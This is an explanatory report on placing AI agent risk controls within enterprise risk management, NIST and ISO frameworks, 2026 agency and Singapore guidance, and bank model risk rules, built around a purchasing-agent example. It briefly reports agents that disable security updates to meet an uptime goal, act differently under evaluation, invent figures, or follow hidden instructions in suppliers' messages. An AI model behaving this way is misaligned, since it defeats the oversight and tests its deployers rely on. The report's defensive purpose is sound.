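# Fitting AI agent risk controls into existing AI governance and enterprise risk frameworks

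## Enterprise risk management, AI governance frameworks and AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that plans steps and takes actions through tools without a person directing each step. A company might use an agent for purchasing, letting it read suppliers' quotations, choose one, place the order and pay the invoice. Such a company probably already keeps a list of its risks and runs a security programme, and it may follow a published framework for governing AI. Most of these arrangements are older than the agent. The company has to decide where in them to place its controls on the agent (measures that make a harmful event less likely or less damaging) and how strict to make those controls.

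### How enterprise risk management works

Enterprise risk management (ERM) is the process by which an organisation identifies, compares and treats all its risks together, under its board's oversight. It rates risks on a common scale, so that the organisation can judge, for example, whether a possible lawsuit deserves more money than a possible server failure. Without ERM, the legal, finance and security departments each rate their own risks in their own terms.

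Organisations usually start from one of two models. The first comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body sponsored by five accounting, finance and auditing associations. COSO issued it in 2004 and revised it in 2017, and *COSO’s ERM Framework*, from the NC State ERM Initiative, counts it among the most widely adopted. Its five components cover governance and culture, strategy, performance, review, and reporting, and they contain twenty principles, such as defining risk appetite and developing a view of the whole portfolio of risks. COSO's summary of the revised framework, *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017), stresses that ERM is more than a list of risks and is neither a department nor a checklist. It also gives boards the job of challenging the risk appetite that management proposes.

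The other model is ISO 31000, general guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for managing any kind of risk. In practice, both models lead to much the same cycle. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the cycle in six steps: establish the context, identify the risks, analyse them, rank them, respond, and keep monitoring.

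The cycle starts with objectives, because a risk is by definition an uncertainty that could affect one. Quinn and colleagues list strategic, operational, reporting and compliance objectives. Leaders then state a risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk they are willing to take in pursuit of those objectives. Risk tolerance turns this broad statement into a limit that someone can check. In an example from Quinn and colleagues, the appetite is that email should work for the large majority of the day, and the tolerance is that no interruption may last more than five minutes during core hours. For the purchasing agent, the appetite might be that the company accepts small purchasing errors in return for faster orders. A matching tolerance would be that no payment above $10,000 goes out without a person's permission, which an engineer can configure much more easily than the appetite.

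The risk register lists an organisation's risks, each with its rating, owner, controls and status. The entry below uses the main fields Quinn and colleagues propose, with invented figures for the purchasing agent.

| Register field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk description | A forged invoice leads the agent to pay a supplier that does not exist |
| Current likelihood | 10% a year |
| Current impact | $200,000 |
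| Current exposure | 10% × $200,000 = $20,000 a year |
| Response | Reduce: a person must approve any payment above $10,000 |
| Residual risk | 10% × $10,000 = $1,000 a year |
| Risk owner | Head of purchasing |
| Status | Approval step in use; next review in six months |

Exposure is likelihood multiplied by impact. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the company applies its controls. The calculation here assumes that a forger who knows about the limit sends one invoice just under it. The risk owner is the named person accountable for the risk and for accepting the residual risk. If the residual risk still exceeds the tolerance, the owner must look for further controls or stop the activity.

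A single exposure figure, calculated as likelihood times impact, can be the same for a rare disaster and a frequent minor loss. Some organisations therefore plot the chance of losing more than a given sum. Quinn and colleagues show an imaginary enterprise with a roughly 38% chance of losing $5 million or more each year, which gives a board more information than an average would.

A company can respond to a risk in four ways. It can avoid the risk by leaving payments to a person, but it then loses whatever the agent would have saved. It can reduce the risk with controls, as in the table. It can transfer part of the cost to someone else, typically an insurer, although Quinn and colleagues point out that no insurer can take over a loss of customers' trust. Or it can accept the risk, if it is within tolerance, and keep monitoring it. Responses also have side effects. The approval step, for example,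 slows down ordering, which the company bought the agent to speed up.

Each important system has a risk register. The organisation combines these registers, and senior leaders use the combined register to produce an enterprise risk profile, a ranked list of the risks that matter most. Quinn and colleagues described this process for cybersecurity. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft from October 2026, applies it to technology risk in general. NIST's announcement of the draft, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), lists AI as one of the disciplines to combine, along with privacy and supply chains. The draft is open for comment until 7 December 2026, so its details may change.

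Enterprise risk management often works less well in practice than its frameworks describe. Quinn and colleagues report that many enterprises do not communicate cybersecurity risks in consistent, repeatable ways, and that they often improvise their methods for estimating those risks in dollars. If an organisation adds AI agents to a risk register built this way, the new entries will have the same weaknesses.

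### The two main AI frameworks

ERM covers every kind of risk and has little to offer on any one of them. Two voluntary frameworks supply the part specific to AI. (The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is binding law.)

The first is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, published in January 2023 for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. It divides the work into four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and accountability across the organisation, and makes senior leaders responsible for setting its tone. The other three apply to particular systems. An organisation uses Map to work out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong, Measure to assess those risks, and Manage to rank and respond to them.

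NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the framework's chapter on risk, states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance" because the acceptable level depends on the use, the organisation and the law. Where no existing rule or sector guideline sets a tolerance, the organisation should define a reasonable one and then use the framework to manage risk against it. NIST concedes that the framework may not be ready to use where people cannot yet decide what risk they would tolerate. The only fixed limit is that an organisation should stop developing and deploying a system that presents unacceptable risk, for instance because severe harm is already occurring, until it can manage that risk. Below that limit, organisations set their own tolerances, so two companies can both follow the framework and give the same purchasing agent very different spending limits.

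NIST advises organisations to fold AI risk into their wider enterprise risk management (ERM) and treat it together with cybersecurity and privacy risks, partly because the risks overlap and partly because it is more efficient. However, ERM rates a risk by its effect on the organisation's own objectives, while NIST also counts harm to individuals, communities and the environment, and observes that residual risk falls directly on users and other affected people. A risk owner who accepts the residual risk of an agent that screens tenants is accepting it largely on the tenants' behalf. A risk register with a single impact column in dollars would need another column to record harm to the tenants.

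In August 2026, NIST's website still carried version 1.0 of the framework, from 2023, with a notice that a revision was in progress. The only changes NIST describes there do not concern agents. They remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, as the White House directed in its AI Action Plan of July 2025.

The second framework, ISO/IEC 42001, is a management system standard that specifies a documented cycle of policies, responsibilities, checks and improvements, which an auditor can certify. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) explains that the standard's requirements sit in clauses 4 to 10 and follow the same structure as ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, so a company certified under one can reuse much of the work for the other. An annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives. Organisations must assess their AI risks,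 and also the impact of any system that could seriously affect individuals, groups or society. Certificates typically last three years, with annual audits in between.

The organisation chooses which of the 38 controls it considers necessary and records them in a Statement of Applicability, where it justifies what it has included and left out. It may also add its own controls, and this is the obvious place for a spending limit or an approval step that is not in the annex. An auditor can check whether the organisation follows its statement. But the audit covers the organisation's processes, and Dhiman notes that the standard does not define which risks are too high, which depends on context, contract or law. A certificate is therefore weak evidence that any particular agent is safe. The first edition, from December 2023, was still current when Dhiman compared the frameworks in mid-2026.

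### What an agent changes

Neither framework excludes agents. NIST's definition of an AI system covers outputs such as predictions, recommendations and decisions, at varying levels of autonomy, and an agent fits within it. The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA have since defined agents separately in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Under that definition, an agent interacts with an environment, receives information and acts autonomously towards a specified goal. It typically consists of at least one generative model plus software that gives the model tools, and it may contain several sub-agents. The agencies write "SI agents", for super intelligence, because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal departments to use that term for AI. The order leaves legal definitions unchanged for now, as Dickey explains in *AI by any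 other name*. NIST also still uses the older name in places. Its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last updated a day after the order, lists the "AI Risk Management Framework".

The first source of strain is that the purchasing agent acts. When a system only recommends a supplier, a buyer who reads the recommendation can catch a mistake before it costs the company money, but when the agent pays the invoice itself, the error and the loss happen together. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) describes this change as a shift from asking whether the model answered correctly to asking whether the system behaved acceptably throughout.

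To pay invoices, the agent also needs access to the bank account and the supplier database. Because it holds access rights, much like an employee, it falls under the security programme as well as the AI policy. Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents*, an opinion article for security managers, warns that agents often hold more access than the people they support, but gives no figures. It recommends the old rule of least privilege, with the agent given only the access its approved task needs, and always less than the person it works for.

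Chained steps create a less familiar risk. The residual risk of $1,000 a year in the register entry above assumes one forged invoice. An agent that works through its inbox overnight could pay twenty forged invoices of $10,000 each. Every payment would be within the limit, no person would see any of them, and the company would lose the original $200,000. If the agent delegates payments to a sub-agent, the company also has to know whether the limit applies to each agent separately or to both together. Koch and Wellbrock stress that the effects of an agent's steps accumulate, and a control that checks one step at a time will miss the total. A daily cap would help here, but only if someone anticipates the need for it.

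Finally, the rating goes out of date. The 10% likelihood described one model with one set of tools. Suppose the vendor replaces the model in March, and in April the IT department lets the agent edit suppliers' bank details. The new model undermines the estimate, and the new permission creates a risk missing from the register, but the next review is not due until the six months are up. NIST cautions that AI risks can grow as systems evolve, and that a developer and a deployer may measure the same risk differently. An organisation could therefore reopen the entry whenever the agent's model, tools or permissions change.

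Most of these features are familiar individually. Payroll software takes actions, and service accounts hold access rights. But payroll software follows a fixed script that someone can read in advance, whereas an agent chooses its own steps, so whoever rates the risk has to rate choices the agent has not yet made.

### Extending the existing programme or building a separate one

An organisation that adopts agents can therefore either extend its existing registers, policies and controls or set up a separate programme for agents with its own inventory, rules and staff.

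NIST's advice on integration favours extending existing frameworks. Help Net Security agrees, arguing that the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 already provide the structure and that the hard part is applying them. Bank supervision offers a partial precedent, since OCC (2026), the US supervisor of national banks, includes extensions of model risk management in its framework for examiners. Dhiman argues that running parallel tracks for certification, internal risk and legal compliance leads to duplicated controls, fragmented accountability and avoidable expense, and a separate programme for agents would add another track. Dhiman's argument is based on documents and practitioners' accounts, not field measurements of the cost of duplication.

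The case for managing agent risk separately starts with gaps in the existing frameworks. Even Dhiman, who wants to unify the frameworks, describes a widening gap between them and agentic AI. Koch and Wellbrock compared 24 sources, nine of them official frameworks or standards documents, and found that the official texts define obligations but do not specify where a running system should check an approval threshold or how it should block an unsafe action. A dedicated team could work on such questions full time and revise its rules faster than a committee that meets quarterly.

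But the gap Koch and Wellbrock found is in engineering, and setting up a separate programme does not in itself fill it. A new policy on agents, with no mechanism behind it, would leave the $10,000 limit as unenforced as the old policy did. Extending the existing framework can also fail, if the company adds the word "agent" to its AI policy but leaves the twenty-invoice problem unsolved. A company that chooses a separate programme will still have to report the residual risks in the units of the main register, because its board sets a single risk appetite and needs to see the purchasing agent's risks alongside all the others.

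## What official guidance asks of organisations that use agents

Several official documents on agents appeared in 2026, and they generally favour extending existing programmes over building separate ones. The main documents come from six national cyber security agencies, Singapore's technology regulator, and a large international group of researchers, companies and officials. NIST has begun work on standards. This guidance is expert judgement about what a careful organisation would do, and none of it is law. Little of it rests on measurements of whether the recommended controls reduce harm.

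### The joint guidance of six cyber security agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced the release on 1 May 2026. The guidance is for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and it concentrates on agents built on large language models.

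The agencies sort the risks into five categories: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Privilege risks come from the access an agent holds, and the agencies' example closely resembles the purchasing agent. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then do everything the agent can, including changing contracts and approving payments. No alert goes off because the actions come from a trusted agent, and the audit log looks normal. Security specialists call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which someone with few rights gets a more privileged party to act for them.

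Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation sets the agent up. An agent may check a permission when it starts and then rely on the stored answer, so an attacker can use a permission that should have lapsed. Behaviour risks arise when the agent does something nobody intended. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts. The agencies also warn that some agents behave differently during an evaluation, which makes pre-launch tests less reliable.

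Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and data. For example, one agent can invent a figure that the next accepts as true, and the error spreads. Accountability risks arise when several agents share a task, such as approving a payment, and nobody can tell from the scattered logs which step went wrong. The head of purchasing may then be held responsible for the resulting loss.

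The register entry for the purchasing agent covered only a forged invoice. Working through the five categories would add other events, such as a compromised tool or an order that nobody can trace to a decision. But the categories overlap. In the procurement example, the excessive access is a privilege risk, the single check at launch is a configuration risk and the misleading log is an accountability risk, yet the company suffers only one loss. If the company gave each category its own dollar figure and added them up, it would count that loss three times.

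### Controls from design to daily operation

The agencies group their controls by stage. The design and development controls are mainly for the people who build agents, and the deployment and operation controls are for vendors and the organisations that run agents. A company that buys its agent can still use the design and development controls as questions to ask the vendor.

At the design stage, developers should give each agent its own cryptographic identity and keep a register of approved agents, so that systems can refuse unlisted agents. They should build in points where a person can interrupt the work or must approve the next step. During development, they should test the agent by attacking it in an isolated sandbox, restrict it to an approved list of tools and keep earlier versions they can restore. An agent should never be able to change its own privileges.

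The agencies say that several agents must agree on actions with moderate stakes, and that a person must also approve actions with high stakes. Relying on agreement among agents looks weak when the stakes are moderate, since the agencies also warn that a compromised agent can exploit trust and consensus among other agents.

At deployment, the organisation should work out how an attacker might use the agent, and its policies should define legal accountability and risk ownership. By default, the agent should stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain, and it should run where it cannot alter the logs. Once the agent is running, the agencies want organisations to monitor its internal steps as well as its outputs, give it credentials only when a privileged action needs them, and require human approval wherever a mistake would have serious consequences. Designers or operators, not the agent,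 should decide which actions need that approval, and should classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility to do so. Most risk registers already have columns for impact and likelihood, so a company could add reversibility as a third.

The agencies also recommend progressive deployment, in which an agent starts with little access and gains more as the organisation learns the agent's limits. The purchasing agent might begin by drafting orders for a buyer to send, then place small orders itself, and only later pay invoices. The organisation should use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce the agent's role. The agencies do not say how many months without a serious error would justify the next step, or what error rate should reverse it. Each organisation has to choose those figures and should include them with its other risk tolerances.

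An appendix lists what an organisation should have in place before it introduces agents, including strong authentication, least privilege, credentials that expire when a job is finished, secure development practices, checks on suppliers and a tested plan for responding to incidents. Almost nothing in the list is specific to AI, so an organisation with a mature security programme will have much of it already, and one without such a programme should probably build one first. The list also includes a rule that an organisation should use only components that their owner fully understands. This is harder to meet than it looks, because the agencies also describe agents' decisions as opaque. Read literally, the rule would exclude any agent built on a language model.

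### The argument for existing security frameworks

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to handle agent security within their established cyber security frameworks rather than as a standalone discipline. They argue that AI systems run on ordinary software, hardware and networks, so they face many of the same threats as other IT systems. As organisations use AI in more of their processes, AI risks become harder to separate from other security risks. Existing frameworks already contain effective principles, such as defence in depth (the use of overlapping layers of protection), and a single framework gives the organisation one consistent assessment. The agencies think this approach matters more for agents than for other AI because autonomy can amplify conventional risks.

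The same agencies concede that governance mechanisms built for people "do not always translate effectively to autonomous AI agents". They do not elaborate, but the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives examples. Current access control systems typically assume that each identity belongs to one individual with a fixed set of permissions. But an agent may act for several people with different permissions, or create sub-agents that need their own permissions.

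In the joint guidance, the agencies also acknowledge that existing threat catalogues concentrate on language models and may miss attacks unique to agents. They consider it insufficient to analyse a system one component at a time, because failures often come from interactions between components. They therefore recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method that examines the whole system, including the people in it.

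These admissions narrow the agencies' argument without defeating it. The agencies make a good case for putting agent controls in the security framework, where staff, reporting lines and incident plans already exist, but they do not show that the existing controls are sufficient. Suppose the company covers the purchasing agent with its access policy, which requires a manager to review every account once a year. Least privilege applies to the agent just as it does to an employee. The annual review works much less well, since an agent can pay twenty forged invoices in one night. The company can keep the framework and its owners, but it has to find and rewrite the controls that depend on a human pace of work or on one person per account.

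### Whose risk tolerance applies

The agencies are less consistent about risk tolerance. They strongly recommend aligning agent controls with an organisation's "existing security model and risk posture", which implies that some organisations may accept more risk than others. Yet in the same passage they tell all organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Later they explain how to isolate high-risk agents and approve high-stakes actions, but there would be little need for this advice if agents were used only for low-risk tasks.

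The agencies may intend the limit to be temporary. Their conclusion advises organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and links this caution to immature security practices, evaluation methods and standards. On that reading, an organisation could go beyond the limit once it had evidence from its own use, if a named risk owner accepted the decision in writing. This is an interpretation, and the wording of the introduction allows no exception.

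The agencies also do not define low risk. A $10,000 payment may be trivial for a bank and serious for a small charity, so the meaning of the common limit depends on each organisation's own scale. The agencies do say that every organisation should put resilience, reversibility and containment before efficiency until standards mature. A board that adopts the guidance accepts that priority as part of its risk appetite, and it should probably do so knowingly, since efficiency is usually the reason for buying an agent.

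### Singapore's framework for agentic AI

Singapore's regulator, IMDA, gives organisations more discretion. It introduced its framework for agentic AI in January 2026 and updated it on 20 May, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The update draws on feedback from more than 60 companies and adds case studies from some of them. The framework is meant for any organisation that wants to deploy agents, whether it builds or buys them.

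The framework has four dimensions:

- **Assess and bound the risks upfront.** The organisation decides whether a task suits an agent, then limits the agent's tools, access and freedom to plan.
- **Make humans meaningfully accountable.** It assigns responsibilities inside and outside the organisation, and makes sure that human approval remains a real check.
- **Implement technical controls and processes.** It tests agents before launch, introduces them gradually and monitors them afterwards.
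- **Enable end-user responsibility.** It tells users what an agent can do and whom to contact when it fails, and trains the employees who work with it.

IMDA treats the four as a loop, so an organisation that finds a problem during monitoring should return to its original assessment. That assessment uses the usual measures of impact and likelihood but adds factors specific to agents. The table applies these factors to the purchasing agent.

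| Factor | Affects | The purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance for error in the task | Impact | Low, because payments must be accurate |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Suppliers' bank details and prices |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Can place orders and pay, as well as read |
| Reversibility | Impact | Orders may create contracts, and payments are hard to recover |
| Access to external systems | Both | Reads suppliers' messages, which may contain hidden instructions, and can send data out |
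| Autonomy | Likelihood | Chooses the supplier itself |
| Complexity of the task | Likelihood | Several steps, some of which need judgement |
| Outside provider | Likelihood | The company may see little of how a vendor's agent works |
| Complexity of the system | Likelihood | Modest with one agent, higher if it delegates to others |

IMDA's factors are more useful than a risk owner's guess at a single probability, because most of them are facts that someone can check. But they do not produce a rating, because IMDA gives no weights and no threshold score for refusing a use case. Two assessors could therefore agree on every factor and still disagree about the agent. After applying its limits, the organisation must decide for itself whether the residual risk is tolerable. GovTech, another Singapore agency, has published a method for scoring agents.

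IMDA also separates an agent's action-space, which is the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, which is how far it decides for itself how to reach a goal. An organisation can adjust either. The company could reduce the purchasing agent's action-space by removing its access to the bank account, or keep that access and reduce the agent's autonomy by giving it a fixed procedure or requiring a person's approval. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, from approving every action to only examining the record afterwards.

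IMDA's guidance on payments is stricter in one place than in another. It advises human approval for irreversible actions and lists payments among its examples. Read strictly, this would require a person to approve every payment. But its description of the levels of human involvement includes an agent that needs approval only for payments above a set amount. The company's $10,000 limit fits this looser version. IMDA also suggests letting individual users set stricter limits, since their risk appetites may differ.

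Approval is only useful if the reviewer considers each proposal carefully. IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, particularly after it has worked well for a while. It suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how long they take over each one. Very few rejections may mean that reviewers are approving everything without reading it, or that the agent's proposals are good. To tell which, the company would need to insert some deliberately wrong proposals. When no reviewer is available, the system should refuse the action by default.

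IMDA prefers fixed technical limits to written instructions wherever possible. For example, removing an agent's access to a tool is a stronger control than telling the agent not to use it. IMDA also recommends controls that operate while the agent runs, such as limits on how often it may use a tool. A daily cap on the purchasing agent's payments would be another such control.

IMDA says that established principles such as transparency, accountability and fairness still apply but need translating for agents, and that organisations should adapt their internal processes. It makes senior leaders responsible for setting goals, permitted uses and the approach to risk management, much as enterprise risk management does. It does not explain how to enter an agent in a risk register. It does recommend defining events that trigger a fresh review, including a new model, a modified tool, worse performance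 or a change in the law, which helps with risk ratings that go out of date between scheduled reviews. A small change to the agent's instructions might need only a light check, while a new model could need a full governance review.

IMDA also raises a risk that a security team could easily overlook. If agents take over the routine work that new employees learn from, the organisation may lose the ability to do that work by hand when an agent fails. The company would therefore need buyers who can still place an order themselves. This belongs in the business continuity plan, which many organisations keep separate from their AI policy.

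### Ten principles from an international meeting

In May 2026, researchers, AI developers and officials met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the priorities, which came out in July. The group also produced ten principles for managing the risks of agents, drawing on research, developers' documents, standards and laws. The table describes each principle and the related responsibilities of the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent.

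| Principle | What it requires | The deployer's part |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Access limited to the current task | Set the limits and decide which actions need fresh permission |
| Traceable identity | A verifiable identity for each agent and a record of who authorised it | Manage credentials and renew them when the model changes |
| Auditability | Records that let others reconstruct what the agent did | Configure the logs and protect them |
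| Validated deployment | Tests and release criteria that suit the agent's autonomy and setting | Set the criteria and choose the level of autonomy |
| Adversarial resilience | The ability to withstand, detect and recover from attacks | Test its own tools, connections and suppliers |
| Multi-agent stability | Resistance to failures that arise between agents | Test agents together as well as singly |
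| Runtime assurance | Checks that the running agent still matches the one that passed the tests | Separate sessions, control memory and set thresholds for stepping in |
| Interruptibility | A way to pause, redirect, stop and reverse the agent that it cannot tamper with | Decide what should trigger an intervention |
| Legibility | An account of the agent's decisions that people can understand | Choose which decisions to flag to users |
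| Human oversight | Human decisions at defined points | Match the form of oversight to risk and reversibility |

The principles differ in maturity. The experts found the strongest agreement at the design stage. They count least privilege among the clearest cases: ready-made tools exist for it, and several governments make similar recommendations. Principles that come from established security engineering are generally easier to apply. Testing and deployment have fewer settled practices. The least developed areas are how many agents behave together and how to secure the outside tools, data and services that agents depend on.

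Some well-established requirements still lack a reliable method for meeting them. Laws and frameworks have long called for AI decisions that people can understand, but the experts report that the usual techniques for explaining a model work poorly for agents, and that an agent's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its decision. Every major framework also calls for human oversight, yet developers report approval fatigue, in which users see so many requests that they approve them without reading. The experts therefore recommend graduated autonomy, which means relaxing the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. They cite usage data from Anthropic in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. This suggests that people can oversee agents differently as they gain experience, but it does not establish that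 they catch as many errors that way.

The experts' most practical contribution may be how they divide duties among the parties involved. For least privilege, the agent's developer should build permissions that apply to one task at a time, the deployer should set them for its own circumstances, and the cloud provider should supply isolated environments where those permissions are enforced. For identity, the developer builds the system that issues credentials, the deployer manages them, and the cloud provider ties each credential to a trusted environment so that a thief cannot use it elsewhere. When one company's agent delegates to another's, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep records and oversight coherent.

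Some entries in the purchasing company's risk register therefore depend on controls it does not operate. The company can set the $10,000 limit, but only the vendor can build a stop function that the agent cannot disable. The company should ask for such functions in the contract. If the vendor cannot provide them, IMDA's advice would be to reconsider whether the deployment still fits the company's risk tolerance.

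The experts also tried to make their principles fit existing frameworks. They adapted their three stages (design and development, testing and deployment, operation and monitoring) from ISO/IEC 42001 and related standards, so that an organisation can place each principle in a cycle it may already follow. They caution that these stages assume clearer boundaries than agents have, because an agent's behaviour may change after testing. For each principle, they list matching laws, standards and official guidance, which helps compliance teams. They ask deployers to set some thresholds according to their own risk tolerance, but otherwise do not connect the principles to risk registers or a board's risk appetite.

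The experts describe their findings as exploratory and acknowledge gaps. The principles concern agents that malfunction or are attacked or misused. They do not cover agents that work exactly as built but effectively pursue the wrong goal, or how to retire an agent safely, for example by cancelling its credentials and stopping its sub-agents. The experts also consider methods for pricing agent failures immature, which limits the use of insurance, a standard way to transfer risk.

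### NIST's work on agent standards

NIST has taken a slower route, through standards. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes plans to support industry in developing standards, encourage common protocols for agent communication, and conduct research on security and identity. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads the work.

In February 2026 the initiative was mostly gathering information. NIST requested information on agent security by 9 March and comments on a concept paper about agents' identity and authorisation by 2 April, and it planned listening sessions for particular sectors. Smith (2026) reported the concept paper on 6 February in *NIST Releases Concept Paper on AI Agent Identity, Authorization Controls*. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the project behind the paper may lead to a demonstration of how existing identity and access standards can work for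 agents. Such a demonstration would directly test the six agencies' argument by showing where those standards work and where they need changes.

By July, the experts who had met in Singapore expected NIST to publish reports adapting security controls for AI systems, with multi-agent threats covered separately. NIST, NSA and CISA later published joint practices for responding to incidents. The initiative's opening documents do not include a NIST checklist that a company could use for an AI purchasing agent. Companies may still want to follow the work because, as Pillsbury points out, NIST's frameworks are not binding but often influence what supervisors expect and what buyers require.

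### Where the guidance agrees and differs

The three finished documents all call for least privilege, a separate identity for each agent, logs, testing before launch, gradual deployment, continuous monitoring and human approval for the most consequential actions. The Australian Signals Directorate and IMDA also advise organisations to ask whether a task needs an agent, since a simpler process may do the job with less risk.

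Agreement on this scale is good evidence of what a company's controls should cover. If they omit something that all three documents include, such as a separate identity for each agent, the company should have a reason. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the three documents were independent. IMDA staff helped to write the Singapore meeting's text, and the experts there used the six agencies' guidance as one source for their list of hazards. Companies that sell agents also took part, and they have practical knowledge but also a commercial interest in what the principles demand.

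Agreement among these documents also does not show that the controls work. The six agencies illustrate their risks with invented scenarios, IMDA collects practices from companies, and the Singapore experts looked for measures that several developers and governments had adopted separately. None of these methods measures how often an approval step stops a bad payment, or how much a company loses without one. The six agencies say that gaps in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. A risk owner who adopts one of these controls therefore cannot rely on the documents for how much it reduces the likelihood of a risk, and has to get that figure from tests, incidents or the company's own records.

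| Question | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | IMDA | Experts at the Singapore meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where do agent controls belong? | In existing cyber security frameworks | In the organisation's own processes, adapted for agents | In the stages of existing ISO/IEC standards |
| Who decides what risk is acceptable? | The organisation, but only for low-risk tasks | The organisation, with stricter limits for users who want them | The deployer, for its own circumstances |
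| When must a person approve? | For high-impact actions and costly errors | For high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | According to risk, reversibility and sensitivity |
| When may autonomy grow? | When continuous evaluation supports it | As the organisation widens the users, tools and systems involved | When the agent has proved reliable |

The differences matter most when an organisation decides how strict to be. A company that follows the six agencies closely would probably let the purchasing agent compare quotations and draft orders, but leave payments to a person. Under IMDA's framework, the same company could let the agent pay small invoices, as long as it had judged the residual risk tolerable and checked that its reviewers were still attentive. The Singapore experts' approach would let the company start with a limit of perhaps $500 and raise the limit as the agent's record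 improved.

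## What laws and bank supervisors require when the system is an agent

Most official guidance lets a company choose its own limits for an agent, but a law can remove some of that choice. The head of purchasing can accept an expected loss of $1,000 a year from forged invoices, because the money belongs to the company, but cannot drop a control that the law requires, however small the expected loss. It helps to mark each control in the risk register as chosen or required, because the company can loosen only the ones it chose.

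Banks also have to consider supervisory guidance, which describes what examiners regard as sound practice but is not law. US bank supervisors began issuing guidance on automated decisions long before agents existed.

### Model risk management

Banks use statistical models to approve loans, price them and flag possible fraud. A faulty model can cost a bank money for years before anyone notices. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance on this problem in 2011. On 17 April 2026, they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2.

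The guidance describes three main practices. The first is an inventory of the models a bank is using or developing, detailed enough to show the risk of each model and of all of them together. The second is validation, normally before a model's first use. Validators examine the model's design and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. The bank keeps monitoring the model once it is in use. If the bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, it should limit the model's use or monitor it more closely. The third, "effective challenge", is critical review by experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have the standing to get changes made.

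How much of this a model needs depends on its materiality, which combines the model's purpose with how heavily the bank's decisions depend on it. For an immaterial model, identifying it and monitoring its performance may be enough. The same principles apply to vendor models, even when the vendor keeps the code secret.

If the company in our example were a bank, these practices would suit its purchasing agent fairly well. The inventory would record the agent's model and tools. Validators could compare a sample of its payments with invoices that staff had checked by hand, and someone outside the purchasing department would challenge the results. Under the guidance, banks should also consider models that share data or assumptions, which would matter if three of the bank's agents ran on the same vendor's language model.

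### The exclusion of agents

But SR 26-2 does not cover the purchasing agent. A footnote calls generative and agentic AI models "novel and rapidly evolving" and says they are "not within the scope of this guidance". It tells banks to use their own risk management and governance practices to choose controls for anything the guidance leaves out. Older kinds of AI remain in scope, so if a lending agent uses a conventional credit-scoring model, the guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent that acts on the score.

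The exclusion has a limited effect because SR 26-2 is not a binding minimum even for the models it covers. The Federal Reserve expects it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

Two opinion articles in American Banker disagree about whether the exclusion was right. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* defends it, arguing that no fixed framework could keep up with the technology. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers must now work out the risks of agents for themselves. It cites a report that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left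 large gaps in coverage. The growth rate is weak evidence about agents in banks because it covers generative AI in general and doesn't show how many cases there were.

The agencies said in April that they would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) listed no such request by 2 December. The request would not impose new rules. It is meant to gather views before the agencies decide whether to act, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

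### What still applies to a bank that runs agents

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads SR 26-2's exclusion of agents narrowly, and considers agents still subject to the risk management and governance expectations that apply to banks in general. Other laws also apply whatever technology a bank uses. For example, a bank that refuses loans through an agent must still obey the laws against discrimination in lending, and cannot use the exclusion as a defense.

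In November 2026 the OCC filled part of the gap with a framework for its own examiners. The OCC says the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic systems, because SR 26-2 already covers the rest. Its sixteen components range from permitted use and human oversight to vendors and internal audit. Under the framework, examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and a bank need not define a separate risk appetite for it. The bank should manage AI's contribution to its existing operational, compliance and credit risks. This is the strongest official support so far for extending an existing programme rather than building a separate one for agents.

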